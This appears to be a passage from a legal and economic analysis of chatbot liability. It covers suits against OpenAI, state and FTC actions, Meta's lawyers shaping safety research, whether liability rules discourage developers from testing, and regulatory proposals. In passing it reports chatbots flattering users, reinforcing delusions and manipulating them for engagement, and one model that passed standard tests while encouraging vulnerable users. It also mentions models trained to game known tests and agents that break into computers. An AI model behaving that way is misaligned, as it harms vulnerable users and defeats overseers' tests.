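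The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting include the more serious claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the attack. Bond reports that the newer complaints allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was one of the officials who overrode the safety team, which OpenAI disputes. Even if the plaintiffs proved that these officials decided not to call the police, that would not by itself show that they wanted the attack to succeed.

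### State and federal investigations

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida's claim that ChatGPT is a defective product doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew.

Any prosecution resulting from Uthmeier's criminal investigation of OpenAI and Altman would have to meet a higher standard. Under Florida law, someone who helps or encourages a crime can be guilty of it only if they intended it to happen. The Florida State University gunman's chat logs include what ChatGPT wrote to him, but they contain no evidence that any employee knew about him before the attack, let alone wanted him to carry it out. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would fit the facts better, although prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that OpenAI's own conduct caused the deaths.

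On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they weren't. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

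Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI failed to disclose "known risks." In support, they cite whistleblowers and other insiders, quick releases with too little safety testing, and guardrails that are easy to get around. Bernard and Hendrix say the insiders' evidence indicates that OpenAI *should be* aware of the dangers. This is a weaker claim than saying OpenAI actually knew, but it may be enough, depending on the state. The consumer protection laws of four of the states differ in the knowledge they require.

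| State | What the state has to prove about knowledge |
|---|---|
| Iowa | Nothing, if it seeks an order or refunds over a false statement |
| Arizona | For civil penalties, that the company knew or should have known its conduct was unlawful |
| Idaho | That the company knew, or with due care should have known, that it was engaging in the deceptive practice |
| Arkansas | Under one main provision, that the company knowingly misrepresented its product |

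So a court in Iowa could order OpenAI to stop making a safety claim without considering what its executives believed, while a court in Arkansas might have to examine their emails. A win for one state wouldn't necessarily mean the others can meet their own requirements.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on AI that improves itself. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) highlights the states' complaints about agents that break into computers. These issues have little to do with training a chatbot on approval. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and will keep improving them.

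In September 2025, the FTC began a study by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law.

A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't accuse a company of knowing anything. If the FTC later sought civil penalties, internal records could help show what the companies knew. A safety claim would be much easier to attack if the company published it a week after its own test contradicted it than if the company made it before the test.

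### What remains undecided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have reached a final decision on any of these questions:

- whether a chatbot maker knew that its product would injure someone, or consciously disregarded that danger
- whether training a chatbot on approval or engagement makes its design defective
- whether a chatbot caused a particular user's suicide or psychotic breakdown
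- whether Section 230 protects the answers a chatbot composes
- how far the First Amendment protects those answers

A jury verdict for a plaintiff may not establish that OpenAI actually knew of a danger if jurors have to decide only whether it knew or should have known, as on the third question about Meta. The parties could also settle before trial, as they did in *Garcia*, and the evidence of what the company knew could stay confidential.

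## Does the law reward developers for not measuring?

The families suing OpenAI want to see its internal tests because a bad result that reached the right executive could help them win punitive damages. If a bad result makes an injury more expensive for the company and ignorance doesn't, a developer that expects such suits may save money by not testing, even when testing would prevent a lot of harm. American law does discourage testing in this way, mainly research into whether a product injures people and how often. The incentive to skip cheap tests of how a chatbot behaves is weaker, and several rules already make ignorance risky.

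### A worthwhile test that the developer skips

Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of having a serious flaw, and a test costing $1 million would reveal it. Fixing the flaw would cost $60 million, including lost engagement. If the flaw weren't fixed, it would cause $100 million of harm, but victims would recover only $50 million because many would never sue or couldn't prove what had injured them. If the developer knew about the flaw and released the chatbot anyway, it would also pay $150 million in punitive damages.

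The developer has three options, with these expected costs:

- Release without testing: 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million
- Test, and fix any flaw: $1 million + 0.3 × $60 million = $19 million
- Test, and release regardless: $1 million + 0.3 × ($50 million + $150 million) = $61 million

Not testing is the cheapest option for the developer, saving it $4 million. The cost to society includes all the harm, no matter who pays for it. Releasing without a test therefore costs society 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million, which is $11 million more than the $19 million cost of testing and fixing.

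Two changes to the law would each reverse the developer's choice. The table shows its expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Developer's choice | Victims recover half | Victims recover everything | Victims recover half, but courts treat an untested flaw as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Test and fix | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Test and release regardless | 61 | 76 | 61 |

Much smaller changes would be enough. Testing becomes the cheapest option if victims recover more than about $63 million of their $100 million, or if the developer thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that a court will punish it for a flaw it never looked for.

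The underlying problem in this example is that victims recover too little. Abolishing the $150 million penalty wouldn't help. Without it, the developer would release the chatbot whatever the test found, because it would rather pay victims $50 million than spend $60 million on a fix. The $1 million test would then be a waste of money.

A penalty can discourage testing when some flaws are too expensive to fix. Suppose a flaw would cause $100 million of harm, and half of the possible flaws would cost $20 million to fix and the other half $120 million. The developer should test, fix a cheap flaw, and leave an expensive one alone, because fixing it would cost more than the harm it prevents. Without a penalty, this would cost the developer $11.5 million, less than the $15 million cost of not testing. With the penalty, the developer would have to fix an expensive flaw too, which would raise the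 expected cost of testing to $22 million, so it would skip the test and leave even the cheap flaws in place. A jury that punished only unjustified decisions wouldn't create this problem, but the developer can't be sure what a jury will think is justified.

The cost of the fix matters as much as the penalty. In the original example, testing pays whenever the fix costs less than about $47 million. For a proxy-optimized model, that cost includes the approval or return visits the developer would lose. A developer therefore has the least reason to look for flaws that make its product popular.

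Testing a chatbot that is already on the market has an additional cost, because a bad result could help people the chatbot has already injured recover more in damages. Suppose the flaw, if it exists, has already done $100 million of harm, and a bad result would increase what those victims recover from $50 million to $80 million. If the chance of a bad result is 30%, this would add $9 million to the expected cost of testing, even if the developer fixed the flaw the same day.

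### What economists expect companies to learn

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied when the threat of lawsuits leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize his result. Under strict liability, a company collects the right amount of information because it pays for all the harm it causes, so it gains by learning how to prevent harm cheaply. Under negligence, the result depends on whether courts consider only the company's precautions or also its decision to stay uninformed. In another 1992 paper, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can make companies investigate too much, since a company that learns the standard of care and meets it avoids liability altogether.

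So economic theory doesn't always predict that companies will stay ignorant. Shavell's result for strict liability corresponds to the column of the table in which victims recover everything, which is unrealistic if victims need the company's research to prove their case. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that Shavell mistakenly assumed plaintiffs could get the information elsewhere.

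Insurance can also weaken the incentive to investigate. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that its product is dangerous and will cost more to insure or make safe. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer not to know, even if the information is free. They also point out that insurers commonly renew policies every year and can charge more after a bad year, so some incentive remains.

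Requiring companies to disclose what they find can weaken their reason to test, according to *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984). If a seller is free to say nothing, buyers may take its silence as a bad sign, so the seller has a reason to test and publish good results. If the law requires a seller to disclose every result, a silent seller can plausibly say that it never tested, and buyers have less reason to be suspicious.

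Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reached a similar conclusion about safety. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers if companies know the same amount either way, but companies learn more when they can keep quiet about bad results. This is true whether companies face no liability or are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, companies don't mind revealing what they know, so a disclosure rule makes no difference.

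Discovery works a bit like mandatory disclosure because it lets plaintiffs obtain results that the company would rather keep private. In the example with cheap and expensive flaws, the developer would run the test if it thought a plaintiff had less than about a 16% chance of ever seeing the result. Making internal research easier to obtain can therefore reduce how much of it companies do. This isn't a good argument for abolishing discovery, since a developer that could keep every result secret would have little reason to fix the flaws it found.

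### Wagner's untested chemicals

Wagner, a law professor, argues that the rules on proving causation were partly responsible for how little testing chemical companies did. When she wrote in 1997, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce.

A person who develops cancer after exposure to a chemical has to prove that the chemical can cause that cancer. Wagner gives two reasons why the proof may not exist. Science cannot answer some questions in practice. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. Other questions go unanswered only because nobody paid for an ordinary study. Courts made plaintiffs bear the consequences of both kinds of uncertainty, although the manufacturer could easily have resolved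 the second. A manufacturer that did no research could usually expect to win, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance."

She pairs this with a "penalty for knowledge." In some states, a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art testing is not liable for dangers discovered only later. But manufacturers can't easily know in advance how much testing is enough, and plaintiffs can often sue in a state without this defense. If a jury decides that a good testing program fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses its protection and has also produced the evidence against itself.

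Wagner made a similar argument about regulation in *Commons Ignorance* (2004). She wrote that environmental laws don't require companies to assess the harm they might cause, and impose more regulation on companies that do assess it.

Part of her argument is weaker for chatbots than for chemicals. The developer gains little by not testing for sycophancy, since outsiders such as Cheng and colleagues can run the test and publish the result. But they can do this only while a version is available. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and anyone who wanted to test it afterward would have needed the company's cooperation or a court order.

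The argument fits research on serious injuries much better. Measuring a small difference in rare injuries can require a study of hundreds of thousands of vulnerable users, as in the earlier example, and no plaintiff could run one. If the developer doesn't run it either, each family has to prove causation without knowing how often the chatbot injures people.

Wagner accepts that ignorance protects a company less when an injury appears immediately or is rare enough to point to a particular substance. Some chatbot injuries are like this. For example, a conversation log may show that the chatbot introduced a user's delusion. Depression is more like an ordinary cancer because it has many possible causes, and a log may not show which one was responsible.

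### Ramakrishnan on AI developers

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, applies the argument to AI companies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). Although he mostly defends negligence law as a way to deal with injuries from AI, he thinks the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company can use its safety research to show that it was careful, but the same research may help a plaintiff prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger.

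Lawsuits discourage companies in every industry from studying the risks of their products, but Ramakrishnan gives two reasons to worry more about AI. First, makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also answer to regulators who can demand tests or recalls, while AI developers face little comparable regulation. Second, AI developers have much of the expertise and technology needed to study their own models. Outside testing groups depend on them for access, and many of these groups have founders and staff who used to work for the developers. If the developers don't study a risk, it may be a long time before anyone else does.

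Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Even if compensation no longer depended on fault, evidence of bad behavior could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would also become more dangerous to the company, since a plaintiff who had it would need little else to win. His example is a developer choosing between running a model on its own servers, where it can log what users do, and letting anyone download it. If a criminal uses the downloaded model for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was. Strict liability would therefore give the developer a reason to allow downloads, even though that is riskier. Negligence would at least let the victims argue that this choice was careless.

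Shavell's result applies when victims can prove what injured them, and strict liability would then encourage testing. The objection applies to current conditions, where victims can't always prove this and strict liability could also encourage companies to keep fewer records.

The suits against AI companies are also some evidence that testing helps defendants. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer responded to a complaint about a model's dangerous behavior by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI said that it had done "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before releasing GPT-4o, and that the model had passed. A company that hadn't tested its model couldn't have said this, and jurors would probably want to know why it hadn't done any testing.

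That defense mainly rewards developers for tests their models pass. A developer can therefore get the benefit without risking a bad result by running many easy tests and avoiding the one its researchers are worried about. A long list of passed tests doesn't show that the company looked for the most likely problem.

A plaintiff who sues a developer for skipping a test also has to show that the test would have prevented the injury. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the test would have caught the flaw, and a 60% chance that the developer would then have fixed it in time. The chance that the test would have prevented the injury is 48%, slightly too low to win. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be more flexible when the carelessness is clear. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman died of a rare lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum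 dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, jurors may infer that the negligence caused it.

A chatbot user's family could try to extend this reasoning to a missing test. The comparison is imperfect because an overdose acts directly on the patient, while a test prevents an injury only if someone acts on the result. But if courts accepted it, a developer could no longer defend itself by pointing out that nobody can know what the test would have found.

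### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The most detailed public evidence of lawyers interfering with safety research comes from a suit that the District of Columbia filed against Meta in October 2023 under the District's consumer protection law. Meta began handing over documents a few months later. It then demanded four back, saying they revealed confidential legal advice. The District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that it could keep them.

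Williams read the documents in private and ruled for the District on October 23, 2025. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

| Document | What the researchers discussed |
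|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them |
| 3 | Lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk in lawsuits |
| 4 | Legal advice about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content |

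Williams wrote that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block," "button up," "limit" and "update" their research, and had done so to limit Meta's liability.

Williams rejected the District's arguments that Meta had lost the right to keep the documents confidential, first by describing them poorly and second through a 2021 interview in which its president of global affairs denied that the company commissioned research and then hid the results it disliked. But she accepted that the crime-fraud exception applied. The District had to show probable cause to believe that Meta had consulted its lawyers for help with a crime or fraud and had misused their advice. Williams read the exception to include other serious misconduct that undermines the court process, and thought that obscuring Meta's liability in the federal lawsuits could qualify.

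Probable cause is much weaker than proof. Williams said in a footnote that she wasn't deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed."

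Even if Meta's statement is entirely accurate, it doesn't fully answer the District, because a lawyer who persuades a team not to run a study leaves no findings to delete or destroy. But lawyers often have good reasons to ask for changes. A researcher may write that a feature "causes" depression when the study found only a correlation, or may describe a legal violation without being qualified to judge. The advice in the first two documents is harder to defend, since the stated reason for removing the findings was who might read them, not whether they were true.

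Williams later refused to reconsider her ruling or let Meta appeal it immediately, and told the company to hand over the documents by January 12, according to *Judge Blocks Meta’s Bid to Hide Key Documents* by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents plaintiffs against Meta. Meta then asked the District's highest court to step in, but on July 16, 2026, the court declined because Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had filed a brief supporting Meta. That standard is very hard to meet, so the decision doesn't mean the appeals judges agreed with Williams.

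Federal judges took a different view. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported in January that the judge overseeing discovery in the federal lawsuits had refused to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about its research on young users. *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) covers a second ruling, which became public in June. State attorneys general had repeatedly tried to obtain messages in which company lawyers urged a Meta employee to alter a slide deck. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang held that the messages were privileged but ordered Meta to produce the original slides.

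The original slides would help most plaintiffs more than the lawyers' messages would. If plaintiffs can compare the original slides with the edited version, they can see what the company removed without knowing who suggested it. The confidentiality of communications between lawyers and clients doesn't extend to the research itself.

Kang's solution works only when an original version of the study exists. If a lawyer persuades researchers not to start a study, there is no earlier version to produce, and the lawyer's message may be the only evidence that anyone considered it. Unless the crime-fraud exception applies, that message can stay confidential. So for a company that wants to protect itself, blocking a study in advance is safer than editing it afterward.

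### Have companies measured less?

The documents in the District's case suggest that fear of lawsuits affected particular studies. They don't show how much research Meta would have done without that fear, and other evidence is mixed.

School districts suing Meta have alleged that it stopped a study because of the results. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to find out what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. According to a court filing that became public in November 2025, those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then cancelled further work. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed. The method did have a real problem, because people who knew they were taking a break might have expected to feel better, but a company that wanted to know the answer could have designed a better study.

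In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after a leak in 2021, the company's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on children's safety in virtual reality. The former employee Frances Haugen had leaked thousands of internal documents, including studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. Meta called the employees' account a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That figure doesn't count any proposals Meta turned down or questions its researchers stopped asking.

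If the employees are right, the leak may have discouraged measurement more than the law did. Haugen's documents embarrassed Meta in newspapers and in Congress before any jury saw them. Ramakrishnan agrees that market pressure and bad publicity discourage testing even without lawsuits. Changing liability rules would therefore remove only part of the incentive not to measure.

Meta didn't stop measuring either. The New Mexico judgment cites unflattering research on younger users from June 2023, during the months when the lawyers were giving their advice.

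The record of chatbot developers is harder to explain as simply choosing not to know. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025, but in August it published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in the model's system card. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that month and published their findings a day after the Raines sued. Anthropic found that nearly all the models it examined were sycophantic to some degree. Two months later, OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, although these were certain to interest plaintiffs' lawyers.

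Lawsuits didn't stop OpenAI from measuring its models' behavior, and they may have encouraged it. The company needed to persuade users, regulators and judges that it was fixing a publicly known problem. Once a flaw is public, a developer gains little by staying ignorant of it and can gain a lot by publishing an improvement.

But most of these tests measured what models say, and OpenAI's October estimates didn't cover how many people ChatGPT had hurt. This is roughly what Wagner's theory predicts, since research on causation is the most useful kind for plaintiffs. It may also reflect how difficult such research is.

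One study counts against the more suspicious explanation. OpenAI voluntarily helped run and write up the four-week randomized experiment by Fang and colleagues on loneliness and dependence, which could have found that chatbots harm people. But the study came out in March 2025, five months before the Raines sued, so it doesn't show what a developer will do when similar results could become evidence in dozens of pending cases.

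### How risky is ignorance already?

Under current law, a company can still be liable for harm it chose not to measure. Under California's rule on known or knowable risks, a developer may have to compensate victims for a danger it never discovered. This increases what victims recover, and in the example an increase of only about $13 million is enough to make testing worthwhile. But the rule depends on what scientists could have known, so it works best for risks that outsiders can study. The rule also doesn't lead to punitive damages.

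Willful blindness is a limited deterrent against skipping tests. The developer in the example thinks there is a 30% chance of a flaw, and Simons believes the doctrine requires a belief of more than 50%. On that view, the developer could skip the test specifically to avoid a damaging result and still not count as knowing about the flaw. Because the doctrine applies to companies that are nearly sure of a problem, it doesn't cover skipping a test whose result nobody can predict, and many of the most useful tests are of that kind.

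A plaintiff could still argue that refusing a $1 million test for a danger this large showed conscious disregard for safety. California requires awareness that harm was probable, so the developer would have a reasonable defense. But in the example, testing becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of punitive damages reaches only about 9%. If a safety researcher had asked for the test in writing and an executive had refused because the result might help plaintiffs, a sensible lawyer would probably put the chance well above 9%.

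Much of this risk comes from how jurors react. Ramakrishnan notes that punitive damages generally depend on how outrageous the defendant's conduct seems, and hiding research seems particularly bad. Concealment was part of the plaintiff's case in the Los Angeles trial, though it may not have been what persuaded the jury. A company deciding whether to block a study has to consider that a lawyer could later read the message blocking it aloud in court.

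Jurors can also be hard on companies that study a danger carefully. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi described a dangerous car to almost 500 mock jurors. He found that carefully comparing the costs and benefits of a safety improvement didn't protect a manufacturer from punitive damages and tended to make them larger. If real jurors react the same way, a developer that measures a risk and reasonably decides that a fix is too expensive could face larger punitive damages than one that never did the calculation.

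Jurors' anger over suppressed research can hurt a company only if they learn of the suppression. A company that destroys an existing study may face sanctions, but no rule requires it to preserve a study that nobody carried out. The company is safest if no employee ever proposed the research. That is hard to arrange at an AI company, where many researchers have published papers on these problems and can easily find another job. Any of the OpenAI employees who spoke to the New York Times could testify if the company had refused their request for a test.

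## Which rules would remove the reward for not measuring?

Under current American law, a developer can sometimes lower its legal risk by ensuring that nobody studies whether its chatbot injures people. Lawmakers could change this by requiring tests, presuming that any evidence a company withholds is unfavorable to it, protecting companies that test, or letting outsiders study the chatbots. They could also make compensation available regardless of what the company knew. Any of these rules works only if testing leaves a developer better off than not testing.

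| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach sycophancy or dependence? | Is a developer that tests better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Only if the developer lists it as a systemic risk | Yes, for the risks on its list |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Almost never | No change |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Suicide and self-harm, but not flattery | Hardly |
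| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, where states have adopted it | Yes, if it causes a recognized injury | Often |
| Federal RISE Act | Bill from 2025 | Only when professionals use the model | Not necessarily |
| California's SB 813 | Bill from 2025 | Depends on the certifier | Yes, if certified |
| Privilege for self-evaluation | Mostly rejected by US courts | Yes | Yes, even if it ignores the result |
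| Embedded assessors | Voluntary | Depends on the agreed scope | Mainly in reputation |

### Required tests and reports

If every developer has to run a test, none gains by skipping it. Punitive damages then no longer discourage testing, but they still give developers a reason to fix the problems they find.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do this. The code is voluntary, according to its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing it gives a company no legal presumption of compliance, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But the Act is binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

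According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the four risks that signatories must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Sycophancy, such as a chatbot agreeing with a lonely user's delusions, doesn't fit that description well.

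Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and write scenarios of how each could arise, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. A chatbot that worsens delusions among hundreds of millions of users could plausibly count as such a risk. But each company lists its own risks, and a company that has never studied this one can more easily leave it out. The code's rules on serious incidents have a similar gap. They cover individual deaths, but the time limit for reporting one starts only when the company finds or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

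The AI Act separately bans some manipulative AI that causes significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, though the threshold for violating it is high. The ban doesn't require developers to test for manipulation, but since it doesn't depend on intent, not knowing the model's effects is a poor defense.

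California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so a thousand deaths that each followed a separate conversation with a model wouldn't count.

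While the bill was before the legislature, its drafters also changed it so that some kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Companies therefore don't have to report some near misses. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which wouldn't have changed the decision of the developer in the earlier example, who saved $4 million by not testing.

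California's SB 243 addresses the injuries in the lawsuits more directly. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in danger to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

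That number will be of little use, because a high count could mean either that a company is good at finding people in danger or that its chatbot is making people worse. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died, so he alone could have added more than 100 referrals to the total. An earlier draft of the bill would have made operators report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have been much more useful, but the legislature removed that requirement.

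SB 243 also directly rewards operators for not knowing that a user is a minor. They must remind minors to take a break at least every three hours, but only if they know the user is a minor. Another California law, AB 1043, takes a better approach. From January 2027, it requires app developers to request a signal of the user's age range from the device or app store, and treats them as knowing what the signal indicates, so they can't avoid the knowledge by declining to ask.

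Neither SB 53 nor SB 243 requires anyone to test for flattery or find out whether users become dependent. In November 2025, Georgetown Law proposed a way to fill much of this gap. It suggested that companies commit to publishing sycophancy tests before each release, study whether long sessions make the flattery worse, and submit to independent audits that government agencies can at least review. It expected few companies to do this voluntarily, because doing so may conflict with how they make money.

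Some of these proposals would backfire if lawmakers adopted them separately. Georgetown Law proposes that companies notify users who received harmful sycophantic replies. This is a good idea, but a company has to search its conversation logs to find those users, so a duty to notify without a duty to search would penalize companies that searched. The economic research on disclosure suggests that a duty to publish results works best when the company also has a duty to produce them.

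Even a compulsory sycophancy test could miss the worst cases. Williams and colleagues' chatbot did as well as the original on standard tests while encouraging a small group of vulnerable users. Developers can also train a model to do well on any test whose questions they know. So a regulator would have to change the questions regularly, keep some of them secret, and include long conversations with simulated users at high risk.

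### Presumptions against companies that withhold evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets victims win without proving everything themselves. It covers products released in the EU after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but the EU has since corrected it. Software counts as a product, whether or not the user pays for it. Suppose someone develops psychosis after months of conversations with a chatbot. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the claim would proceed like this:

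1. The user shows a type of damage that the directive covers. A medically recognized psychological injury counts, but loneliness alone doesn't.
2. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as chat logs and a psychiatrist's report.
3. At the user's request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
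4. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.
5. Once there is an established defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such a defect typically causes injuries of that kind.
6. If technical or scientific complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the user shows that what the court is presuming is likely.
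7. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The fourth step punishes developers that hide tests but not those that never ran any, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal."

The sixth step is more useful against ignorance, because a developer with no tests has little evidence to offer in reply. One that has tested its chatbot carefully may be able to show that it rarely encourages delusions, or that users of a safer version became ill just as often. The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if the objective state of scientific knowledge couldn't have revealed the defect, so the company's own ignorance doesn't help. For a chatbot that the developer keeps updating, that knowledge is judged over the whole period the developer controls it.

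Other parts of the directive also favor testing. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured user. The directive provides for compensation and doesn't add punitive damages, so a bad test result costs a company less than it could in California. A developer can still lose by testing, because the result may make a weak claim likely enough to trigger a presumption. Courts will also have to decide whether psychosis is a typical injury from a sycophantic chatbot, and published research doesn't yet establish that it is.

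European courts may also see more of what company lawyers tell researchers. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states don't treat the advice of in-house lawyers as confidential. In those countries, a company lawyer's message blocking a study could become evidence, whereas an American plaintiff might never see it.

The directive takes effect only as each country adopts it, and many are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states as finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27. By December 4, Austria's government had consulted on a draft but hadn't sent a bill to parliament. So at least four countries have finished,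 and others may have done so since August.

If a country is late in adopting a directive, a user there can't normally enforce it directly against a private company. The courts would have to apply the old law, reading it in line with the directive as far as they can, and the user might be able to sue the government for the delay. If a chatbot was already on the market, a court may also have to decide whether an update changed it so much that it counts as a new product.

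National laws may differ too. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty for the sixth step, and that Finland won't allow the defense that science couldn't have revealed the defect. The Finnish approach gives a developer the most reason to look for defects, because the developer would be responsible even for undiscoverable ones.

The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to help victims prove that an AI company was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules and the center-right said the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Covering testing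 makes sense when an AI agent could break into someone else's computers during the test. But a sycophancy test with simulated users endangers nobody, and extra liability would only be another reason not to run it.

### Protection for companies that test

Lawmakers could instead reduce the legal risk that testing creates for the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) explains that, in principle, immunity from lawsuits encourages companies to be fully open about their practices, which helps others prevent harm. Two bills from 2025 offered a version of this bargain, but neither became law that year.

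The federal RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would have protected developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their models to serve clients. In return, developers would have had to publish information about how their models work and tell the professionals about known failures. The bill wouldn't have affected the suits against OpenAI by families whose relatives used ChatGPT on their own.

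The bill's immunity also depended on what the developer knew. A developer that discovered a serious failure would have had to document it promptly or risk losing immunity, but it could have avoided that duty by not looking for failures. The bill excluded reckless conduct from immunity, which might have covered the most blatant cases of not looking. But it mainly rewarded developers for disclosing what they already knew and gave them little reason to find out more.

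As introduced, California's SB 813 would have let private organizations approved by the state certify AI models, and certification would have given the developer a defense in suits over personal injury or property damage. A developer would have had to give the certifier some information about its model, so it couldn't have earned the defense by staying ignorant. But how much it had to learn would have depended on what certifiers required. If they had tested only whether a model helps users with weapons, the developer would have had the same defense when its certified model harmed vulnerable users by flattering them.

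A privilege for self-evaluation would let companies keep candid reviews of their own conduct out of lawsuits. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed a patient's death, because doctors might not criticize one another honestly if plaintiffs could read what they said. Most courts have since declined to extend the idea. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ruled that even if such a privilege exists, it doesn't cover routine safety reviews from before an accident. The court thought companies already have good reasons to conduct these reviews, such as avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

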